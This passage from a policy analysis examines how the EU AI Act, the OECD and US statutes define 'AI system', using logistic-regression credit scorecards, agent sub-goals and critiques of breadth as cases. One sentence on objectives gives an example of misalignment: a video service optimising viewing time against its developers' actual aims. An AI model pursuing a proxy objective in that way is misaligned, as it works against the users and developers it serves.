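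*Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the Guidelines. The dispute led to paragraph 42, which excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation or to speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that such models can infer, but excludes them because they "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

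Paragraph 42 reverses the logic of Recital 12, under which the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so that a system that can infer has already gone beyond basic data processing. Paragraph 42 is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 46, where the European Commission describes basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, because logistic regression learns its weights during the build phase.

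The paragraph also has a technical problem, which Poretschkin (2026) points out in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* Logistic regression is a statistical model, not an optimisation method. Developers fit it by using optimisation to minimise a measure of its errors, but they fit other machine-learning models in the same way, so if that were enough to exclude a system, neural networks would also be excluded.

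Some readers therefore think the exclusion in paragraph 42 is narrower than it looks. Villalobos-Quesada suggests that the Commission probably meant to exclude tools that speed up fitting regressions, not the regressions themselves. ICCL also reads the exclusion as limited to optimisation, and concludes that the Act covers logistic regression when an organisation uses it to make decisions about people.

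Leaseurope disagrees on the substance. It says that it and other financial groups helped persuade the Commission to take a narrower view of AI, but accepts that the status of long-established statistical models is still open to interpretation. It describes logistic regression as a traditional "rule-based" model that is deterministic, interpretable and fixed after deployment. These properties may be good reasons to regulate it lightly, but they are not tests in Article 3(1). The Act makes adaptiveness optional, and a trained image classifier can also be deterministic and fixed. The term "rule-based" is also inaccurate for the model's weights, which come from data.

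The drafting history is also weak evidence for inclusion. The Council's 2022 draft, which removed the annex of techniques, named logistic regression in a recital as an example of machine learning, according to Poretschkin. The final recital does not mention it, perhaps because legislators thought the example unnecessary or wanted to avoid the argument.

A medical case shows how hard the Guidelines are to apply. Villalobos-Quesada checked SPIDeRR against all seven elements of the definition. SPIDeRR is a logistic regression system, not yet in use, that estimates the probability of rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the questions, and an algorithm estimated the weight of each answer from data during development. After deployment, however, SPIDeRR will only apply a fixed formula to the answers a patient enters.

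Villalobos-Quesada could not reach a firm conclusion, because SPIDeRR might have only a narrow capacity to infer but did not seem to match any of the Commission's examples of excluded systems. One could argue that the use phase should matter more, because the Act regulates products on the market. But the Commission says that an element need not be present in both phases, which points towards including SPIDeRR. Including it also seems the better reading of Recital 12, since a fitted regression is a model that somebody derived from data.

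### Two credit scorecards

Credit scoring often involves steps before the regression, and these may matter as much as the regression itself. Poretschkin's study, from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, grades systems by how far data, rather than people, shape how inputs become outputs. The table's last two columns give each level's legal status under the two readings of the Guidelines that the study considers.

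| Level | What data determine | Examples | Status if paragraph 42 excludes regression | Status if fitting weights counts as inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules, simple averages | Not AI | Not AI |
| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Probably not AI | AI |
| 2 | A choice among options that people listed | Automatic selection of variables | Unclear | AI |
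| 3a | An explicit structure | Decision trees | AI | AI |
| 3b | An implicit structure, such as similarity between cases | Nearest-neighbour methods | AI | AI |
| 4 | The features the system uses to represent its inputs | Deep neural networks, large language models | AI | AI |

The framework does not set a legal threshold. Poretschkin is confident that systems at level 0 are outside the Act and that those at levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer, but leaves levels 1 and 2 undecided. The levels apply only to systems that learn from data, so they cannot be used to classify expert systems or Deep Blue.

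To test the framework, the study built two scorecards to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic and adds them up. The study used a public set of 150,000 borrower records, 70% to build the scorecards and 30% to test them. For ethical reasons, it left out age and number of dependents.

Both scorecards sort each characteristic into bands, such as ranges of monthly income, and use logistic regression to weight them. They also follow the same conventions, such as requiring each band to contain at least 5% of the cases and generally not letting a higher income count against an applicant. An extra 20 points means that the odds of the borrower not defaulting are twice as high.

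The scorecards differ in whether people or algorithms set the bands and selected the characteristics. For the semi-automated scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm set the boundaries by finding splits that reduce entropy, which is zero when everyone in a group has the same outcome and highest when half of them default. Another algorithm then added characteristics one at a time, as long as each improved the predictions by at least a set amount. For the manual scorecard, people used tables of default rates to draw the boundaries, and kept the characteristics that scored high enough on a standard measure of predictive value.

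The results were very similar. For the number of payments between 30 and 59 days late, both methods produced the same three bands, and the points differed by at most one. For income, the algorithm made eight bands with boundaries such as 3,332.5 and 10,284, while people made five with round numbers such as 3,000 and 10,000.

Poretschkin compared the scorecards' accuracy using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model will rate a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who did not default. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The semi-automated scorecard scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502, so the semi-automated scorecard would correctly order about 15 more of every 10,000 such pairs. It had a somewhat larger lead in average precision (0.3737 against 0.3602), a measure better suited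 to rare outcomes such as default.

The study grades a whole workflow by its highest-level component. The decision tree puts the semi-automated scorecard at level 3a, while the manual scorecard reaches only level 1. If paragraph 42 excludes logistic regression, the semi-automated scorecard is an AI system and the manual one probably is not, even though a customer would get nearly the same score from either. The legal test concerns how the developers arrived at a scorecard, not how well it ranks borrowers, as measured by AUROC.

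In Poretschkin's analysis, a scorecard stays at level 3a if people merge two of the algorithm's bands, but the tree no longer contributes if they replace all the boundaries with their own. A bank might therefore easily avoid the Act by having its staff redraw the bands, with almost no loss of accuracy. The distinction between manual and algorithmic bands is also less clear than the levels make it seem, because the people who drew the manual bands looked at default rates from the same data and did by eye roughly what the tree calculated.

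The Commission also excludes simple prediction systems, "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". If logistic regression counts as such a rule, both scorecards might fall outside the Act, because the manual one performs nearly as well as the semi-automated one. But the Commission's examples are all averages or similarly trivial estimates, so it probably meant rules much simpler than logistic regression.

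### Who can settle the meaning?

The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission (2025) issued them on 6 February and formally adopted them on 29 July. Villalobos-Quesada still used the July text in September 2026. Some member states, including the Netherlands, have published their own guidance, so until the Court rules, the same scorecard could count as AI in one country but not in another.

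Two Bulgarian cases have brought the AI Act before the Court, and Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believes they are the first. In the earlier case, a mobile operator is suing a customer. The questions in the Official Journal's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) mostly concern consumer law and whether the customer can demand an explanation of automatically generated invoices, and none concerns the definition of an AI system.

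The later case, a dispute between two insurers, comes closer to the question of what counts as inferring. An expert witness used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The Bulgarian court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The Court of Justice could answer by deciding whether such software infers. But EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, notes that the relevant high-risk entry covers systems used by or on behalf of a judicial authority. The Court could rule that an expert witness is not a judicial authority, without interpreting the definition of AI.

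## Do "objectives" help, and is the definition too broad?

An AI system has to infer its outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". If most ordinary software had no objectives, this phrase could help distinguish AI from it where "infers" is unclear.

### Four kinds of objective

The OECD describes four kinds of objective in its memorandum on the 2023 text, and says that they can overlap in one system:

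- Some objectives are explicit and human-defined. The developer writes the goal into the system, for example as a formula that scores possible results. Game-playing programs, simple classifiers and planning algorithms work this way.
- Some are implicit in rules. A self-driving car may have the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." Its designer wants it to obey the law and avoid accidents, but the code contains neither goal.
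- Some are implicit in training data. A large language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know what objectives the data contain.
- Some are not fully known in advance. A recommender system may learn what a user likes from the user's feedback, and so gradually find out what it is meant to achieve.

An explicit objective can still differ from what the developers intended, which AI safety researchers call "misalignment". For example, developers might program a video service to maximise viewing time when their goal is to satisfy viewers.

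The list does not cleanly separate explicit from implicit objectives. The OECD puts language models in the third group, but also says that developers give them the objective to "predict the next word". The European Commission would call that objective explicit, because it counts optimising a cost function or a probability as a directly encoded goal. The definition covers both kinds of objective, so the difference does not matter legally.

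The Commission also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. The purpose often matters more under the AI Act. For example, a program that ranks documents by how well they match a description could search a recipe archive or sort job applications. Its objective is the same in both cases, but only the second use is high-risk.

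### What the element excludes

The Commission defines implicit objectives as goals that people can deduce from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. By that standard, it is hard to think of software without an implicit objective. A lift that returns to the ground floor when idle has the implicit objective of shortening waits in the lobby.

The exclusions in the Commission Guidelines all concern how a system works or how well it performs, and none depends on a missing objective. Some of the excluded systems have explicit objectives. The OECD lists game-playing systems as examples of systems with explicit objectives, and the Commission excludes a chess program. Developers also train the excluded weather component by minimising a cost function, namely its error against the full physical calculation.

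Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, repeats an older objection that "goal" is as difficult to define as "intelligence", so a definition based on goals only replaces one difficult term with another. Schuett also warns that some definitions exclude systems that fail to achieve their goals, such as a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. The OECD's wording avoids this second problem because a system must work "for" an objective but need not achieve it.

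### An agent that sets its own sub-goals

The choice between "human-defined" and "explicit or implicit" objectives matters most for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep popular products in stock over the winter. The agent decides it needs a sales forecast, a second supplier and a lower price from the first supplier, and hands the price negotiation to another agent. The owner chose the overall goal but none of the sub-goals.

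The objectives element is easy to satisfy under the 2023 text. It does not matter who set an objective, and the OECD says that some AI systems develop "implicit sub-objectives" and sometimes set objectives for other systems. The negotiating agent therefore meets this element too, even though its instructions came from a machine.

The US statutory definition requires more argument, because it refers to "a given set of human-defined objectives". One could argue that every sub-goal serves the owner's request, so a person defined the objective that counts. The statute also covers any system that "can" make decisions for human-defined objectives, whatever else it does. The negotiating agent also qualifies, because a person could give it its task directly. Only a system that could never take an objective from a person would clearly fall outside the definition.

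Two contributors to the handbook by Adams and colleagues are less comfortable with the phrase. Custis notes that people may not define all the objectives of AI agents, and compares this with Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", a training method in which AI models guide another model's development according to principles that people wrote. These principles are at least one step more abstract than objectives, and Custis thinks the 2023 wording captures this better. Walker likes that "human-defined" emphasises human responsibility, but wants Congress to update the law for agents that increasingly define their own intentions.

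A company could try to avoid the law by arguing that no person defined the objective behind a harmful decision. The argument would become more plausible as systems became more independent, which is when regulators would most want the law to apply. However, the statute classifies systems, not individual decisions, so a court would have good reason to reject this argument.

### Mitchell's critique

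In the same handbook, Mitchell argues that the 2023 revision made the definition worse. She asks what an implicit objective is, and suggests that it may be a goal that a system sets itself in order to meet a person's request. For example, a system told to "make me a sandwich" adopts the goals of getting out the bread and cutting it. The OECD's examples mostly concern traffic rules and training data instead, and it mentions sub-goals only briefly. The OECD does answer her question in its memorandum, but legislatures that copy the definition don't include that explanation.

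Mitchell also objects that deleting "human-defined" removed people from the definition. She thinks this makes AI seem to exist outside human creation and encourages hype. The OECD replies that an AI system's objectives, even implicit ones, "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development. This is true but does not prove much, because someone can start a project without defining its objectives. The OECD itself says that engineers may not know what objectives are in their data.

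A better reply is that a product's definition does not have to identify the people responsible for it. The OECD says it deliberately left out liability, which "ultimately rests with humans". A law can deal with responsibility separately, as Colorado's act does by giving duties to "developers" and "deployers".

She would also like the definition to recognise training data, which people often create and companies may use at the expense of those people's rights. The OECD says it added "from the input it receives" partly to stress the role of data. The definition could mention training data more directly without harm, but requiring it would exclude programs built on hand-written rules, such as the early chatbot ELIZA and the translation system SYSTRAN. Mitchell regards both as AI and criticises the word "infers" for excluding them.

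Her other complaint about "infers" is that the word ordinarily suggests reasoning, judgement and opinions, so readers may conclude that anything that infers can think. The OECD uses it more plainly, to mean computing an output from an input. An image recogniser, for example, passes pixels through a neural network, which the OECD describes as an algebraic expression made of additions, multiplications and certain nonlinear operations. This explanation doesn't imply thought, but it also describes a great deal of ordinary calculation.

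Mitchell's example of that breadth is a traditional weather forecasting system. The system takes in temperature, pressure and satellite images, and applies equations from fluid dynamics and thermodynamics to predict rain or storms. People put on coats and farmers decide when to plant based on the forecast, so the output influences a physical environment. The system seems to meet the OECD definition if "infers" has its plain meaning, although most people would not call it AI. The example applies less clearly to the AI Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems based only on rules that people defined.

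However, the weather example is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's view that Deep Blue does not infer. The forecast and the chess program both use human-written procedures to process new information. Mitchell is right that the text does not say whether "infers" has a broad meaning, which would cover both, or a narrow one, which would cover neither. But under either meaning, the definition cannot cover the forecast and exclude Deep Blue.

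### The wider dispute over breadth

Complaints about breadth began with the EU's first draft. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that the draft classified almost all existing and future software as AI. *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate* (2025) reports that when the Commission later consulted on its Guidelines, a major concern was that the final definition might still include traditional software. The report also cautions that the respondents may not have represented the people most affected by AI systems.

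*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) scores definitions of AI against seven conditions, including that a definition should cover all AI techniques, exclude computing that is not AI, and exclude work outside computing. A definition that breaks either of the two exclusion conditions is rated a "critical risk" for overregulation. Both OECD texts received this rating in the study's first version, and the 2023 text did better than the earlier one only because it covered generative AI.

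Bezerra and colleagues' examples include a thermostat, a dashboard that helps managers make decisions, and a steam-engine governor (a mechanical device that closes a valve when the engine runs too fast). The examples work fairly well against the 2019 text, since a thermostat can be said to make decisions that influence a real environment. They are weaker against the 2023 text because Bezerra and colleagues treat "infers … how to generate" as equivalent to the older "make", without showing that a thermostat infers anything. The governor would also fail the Commission's reading of "machine-based", which requires computation.

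One proposed remedy is a list of techniques that only AI systems use. Its proponents criticise existing lists for including fields such as optimisation and statistics, which are much wider than AI. A stricter list would avoid that problem, but it would presumably omit methods that AI shares with other fields, such as logistic regression, which belongs to both statistics and machine learning. Omitting logistic regression would also exclude many credit-scoring systems.

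Software developers had a similar argument while the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, was drafting a definition of open-source AI that borrowed the OECD's wording. In a forum thread, *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*, a participant called fontana described the wording as "both too broad and too vague" and imagined two spam filters that do roughly the same thing, only one of which uses machine learning. If both are AI systems, conventional software might have to meet a new standard for no good reason, and if only one is, people need an explanation of why.

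Stefano Maffulli, who defended the draft, replied that the group needed some agreed definition, because earlier discussions without one had gone "all over the place". He asked for more precise wording, but fontana answered that the project did not need to define AI. Another participant suggested making the two open-source standards equivalent wherever it was unclear which applied, so that classifying a program as AI would rarely matter. For this project, the important technical difference was whether a program came with learned weights, which users need to study or change it, and the project could refer to weights directly instead of to AI.

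Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, worried about the opposite mistake. Her Wired essay, "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI", appeared in March 2022, during negotiations on the AI Act. The handbook by Adams and colleagues presents the essay as a criticism of the OECD definition for being vague about autonomy and adaptiveness. This is probably a misunderstanding, since the OECD text did not mention adaptiveness at the time.

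Bryson's essay opposed calls to restrict AI to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning that people ordinarily consider intelligent, according to quotations in *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, a summary from Bryson's own university, the Hertie School. Bryson feared that this restriction would leave systems without oversight. The essay favoured a simple, broad definition and warned that a poorly drawn one might push organisations towards the second-best system. The credit scorecards support the worry about narrow definitions, because a bank might escape the Act by redrawing an algorithm's bands by hand. Bryson was later satisfied with the outcome, calling the finished Act "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025).

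### Is breadth a problem in practice?

The OECD made its definition broad on purpose. It says that the definition includes both simple and complex systems, and that a simple system can still be dangerous, although its safety may be easier to prove. Governments that use the definition may need to add criteria. Boone (2025) writes in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act* that a definition should also be broad enough to cover future technology.

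In the EU, the extra criteria are the Act's lists of prohibited, high-risk and other regulated uses, which is why the Commission expects most AI systems to face no requirements. The law firm Linklaters calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" in its commentary on the Guidelines. The firm argues that the technology in the most heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, and that whether a system is AI is "largely academic" elsewhere.

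Credit scoring is an important exception. It is unclear whether logistic regression meets the definition, and the answer can determine whether a lender has extensive duties or none. The complaint here is that the definition may be too narrow, and defending its breadth does not address that.

The defence also fails when a law gives duties to everyone who uses an AI system. The AI Act as passed in 2024 had one such duty, which required organisations that provided or used any AI system to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. This duty does not fit the Commission's statement about most systems. A company unsure whether its sales forecast counted as AI would not know whether it had to train the people who used the forecast.

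That duty was fairly light, but a legislature could do more damage by copying the OECD's text without the limits. For instance, a law might require any business that uses an AI system to notify its customers. Under the broad meaning of "infers", that could include a garden centre that displays a weather forecast. By Schuett's test, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation *given the aim of the particular law*. The same definition can therefore be harmless in a research programme but excessive in a disclosure law.

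### Rewriting the definition

Walker's proposed redraft of the US definition is mainly an update. It covers systems that "generate, predict, recommend, or decide outputs" for "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". It adds new content to what the statute's third step can produce, and mentions autonomy, adaptivity, and both general-purpose and narrow systems.

"Indirect" works well for the shop owner's agent because it keeps people in the definition while covering sub-goals that nobody chose individually. The redraft puts this in the definition itself, whereas the OECD addresses it only in a memorandum, in a remark about tracing objectives. The redraft would also settle whether the law covers text generators. But it does little to narrow the definition, because it adds outputs and objectives without a clear way to exclude ordinary software.

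CAIDP Europe, a policy group, proposed a definition with neither "objectives" nor "infers". It covers machine-based systems whose outputs "may mimic human behaviour" and can influence physical or virtual environments. The word "may" makes the mimicry optional, so the definition would cover almost any program. The "infers" test is unclear, but removing it leaves no test that excludes many programs.

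The European Law Institute, a body that works on improving European law, proposed to measure AI by degrees. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor, and Bernhard Nessler, an AI researcher, drafted its response to the Commission, which it submitted on 11 December 2024 (European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024)). They considered three factors, which European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) sets out:

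1. how much data or specialist knowledge went into developing the system;
2. how far the system creates know-how while it operates; and
3. how far its outputs are formally indeterminate.

This fits the OECD's view that AI and other software lie on a continuum. The first factor includes specialist knowledge as well as data, so unlike Poretschkin's levels it also applies to expert systems. A large language model would presumably score highly on the first and third factors, and an average of last week's temperatures would score low on all three. Cases in between are harder, such as a physics-based forecast, which contains much specialist knowledge but whose equations learn nothing while they run. A regulator would still need to decide how to weigh the factors and where to put the threshold.

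The Commission did not base its Guidelines on these factors. Two weeks after the Guidelines came out, Wendehorst and Nessler warned at the institute's webinar that the Guidelines could misclassify spelling and grammar checkers as AI. Karine Perset, who led the OECD's AI division, also called for refining the definition further.

### Regulating without the word "AI"

Schuett would stop using the term "AI" to define what a law covers. Legal definitions should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practical and flexible. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI are flexible but imprecise, and that they fail both requirements on coverage. Whether they are understandable and practical is, in Schuett's view, debatable. The 2019 OECD definition is among those that cover too much.

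Schuett's alternative is for lawmakers to start with the risk they want to reduce and then identify its main causes. These might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as moving physical objects. Under a law on facial recognition, for example, no one would need to decide whether a particular matching algorithm was intelligent. However, lawmakers have to anticipate the dangerous applications and may need a new law when they miss one. Terms such as "reinforcement learning" are narrower than "AI", but their boundaries are also disputed.

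The AI Act already partly uses this approach, since its high-risk list consists largely of applications. But a system must also meet the definition of AI. For credit scoring, the definition adds uncertainty without identifying any additional risk to borrowers.

Laws on automated decisions remove that first test. Canada's directive for government departments covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", as Custis quotes it, and lists rules-based systems and regression among the techniques. Wording like this would cover both credit scorecards, as well as one whose rules a bank employee invented. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 took a similar approach. Adams and colleagues note in their handbook that such definitions needed no update after ChatGPT because they did not depend on a particular technique.

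The definitions can still be too broad. Bezerra and colleagues gave the 2023 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act the same "critical risk" score as the OECD texts, because the only computing it excluded was "passive computing infrastructure". *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a similar difficulty in New York City, where a task force on automated decision systems faced the objection that its subject might include spreadsheet formulas.

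A legislature can reduce this problem by limiting the law to important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. A spreadsheet formula that determines who gets a loan may deserve the same scrutiny as a neural network. Such a limit works well for discrimination and unfair refusals, but not for every harm that AI can cause. For example, the law would not cover a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice.
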